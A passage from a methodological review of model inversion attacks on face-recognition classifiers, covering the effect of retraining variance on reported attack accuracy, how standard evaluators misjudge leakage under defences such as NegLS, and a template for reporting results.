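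None of these margins includes the variation from training the model. Training starts from partly random values and takes the images in random order, so two runs of the same procedure give different models. Torp and colleagues report an attack accuracy of 0.882 for an undefended ResNet-152 on FaceScrub, and Smith and colleagues report 0.823. The second figure comes from 100 people instead of 530, but retraining alone could explain the gap. The five undefended models in the AT-AT experiment averaged 0.842 with a margin of 0.029, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.8 percentage points between models. Two models trained the same way could easily differ by up to 8 points.

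The 5.6-point gap between TL-DMI and RoLSS may also disappear after retraining, though the judge's scores could vary less than attack accuracy does. With five models per defence and the same spread, the margin of error for a difference in averages is about 4 points. If training that many models is impractical, the developer should at least retrain the undefended model and the two leading defences.

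### Overstated or understated leakage

Ho and colleagues kept the attacks fixed, found that the evaluation classifier counts many wrong faces as successes, and concluded that researchers have overestimated the threat from model inversion. Smith and colleagues concluded that standard evaluations significantly underestimate leakage, because a better search recovered more from the same target models. Both conclusions can be right, since they mostly concern different errors.

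A rough calculation shows how the errors combine. On ResNet-101, the judge confirmed about 30% of counted successes without a defence and 20% with NegLS. If those shares also hold for the tuned attacks on ResNet-152, whose accuracies are 97% and 69%, about 29% and 14% of the images would be confirmed successes. The standard evaluation gives 82% and 11%. It greatly overstates leakage from the undefended model and slightly understates leakage from NegLS, and both errors make the defence look more effective. The standard evaluation suggests that NegLS removes 87% of the leakage, but the combined estimate is only about half. The confirmed shares could easily differ between attacks, so only the direction of the correction is reasonably safe.

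The two papers overlap on scoring in one case, because Smith and colleagues also argue that the standard evaluator misses correct faces from adversarially trained models. Ho and colleagues tested no such models, so their results do not contradict this claim. A judge would have to score images from those models to settle it.

### A reporting template

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Claim | Likeness, a particular photograph or an attribute, and whom it concerns |
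| Target models | Architecture, private data, test accuracy, number of retrained copies, and undefended models of matching accuracy |
| Defence | Settings at several strengths, and costs such as lower robust accuracy |
| Attacker | Access to the model, auxiliary data and generator |
| Search | Every setting tried, the budget per model, the setting chosen and the checks for a failed search |
| Outputs | Number of people attacked, images kept for each and the rule for selecting them |
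| Controls | Success of the generator alone, and of the attack on a model that never saw the target |
| Likeness | Share of images that people confirm, or that a judge accepts with its errors measured on the same set-up |
| Classifier scores | Attack accuracy from a standard and a robust evaluator, with the held-out accuracy of each |
| Distance and realism | FaceNet distance with its threshold, and FID with the number of images in each set |
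| Variety | Coverage or DDCS with the matching rule, if the claim concerns particular photographs |
| Uncertainty | Intervals from resampling people, paired differences between defences, and the spread between retrained models |
| Ranking | All measures side by side, the defences that no other beats on every measure, and any pair whose order depends on the measure |

With invented numbers, the main result might read: "Under the strongest of 12 attack settings, people confirmed 14% of reconstructions from the defended models and 22% of those from undefended models of equal accuracy. The difference is 8 percentage points (95% interval 4 to 12), based on 530 people and five trained models of each kind. The generator alone scored 1%."
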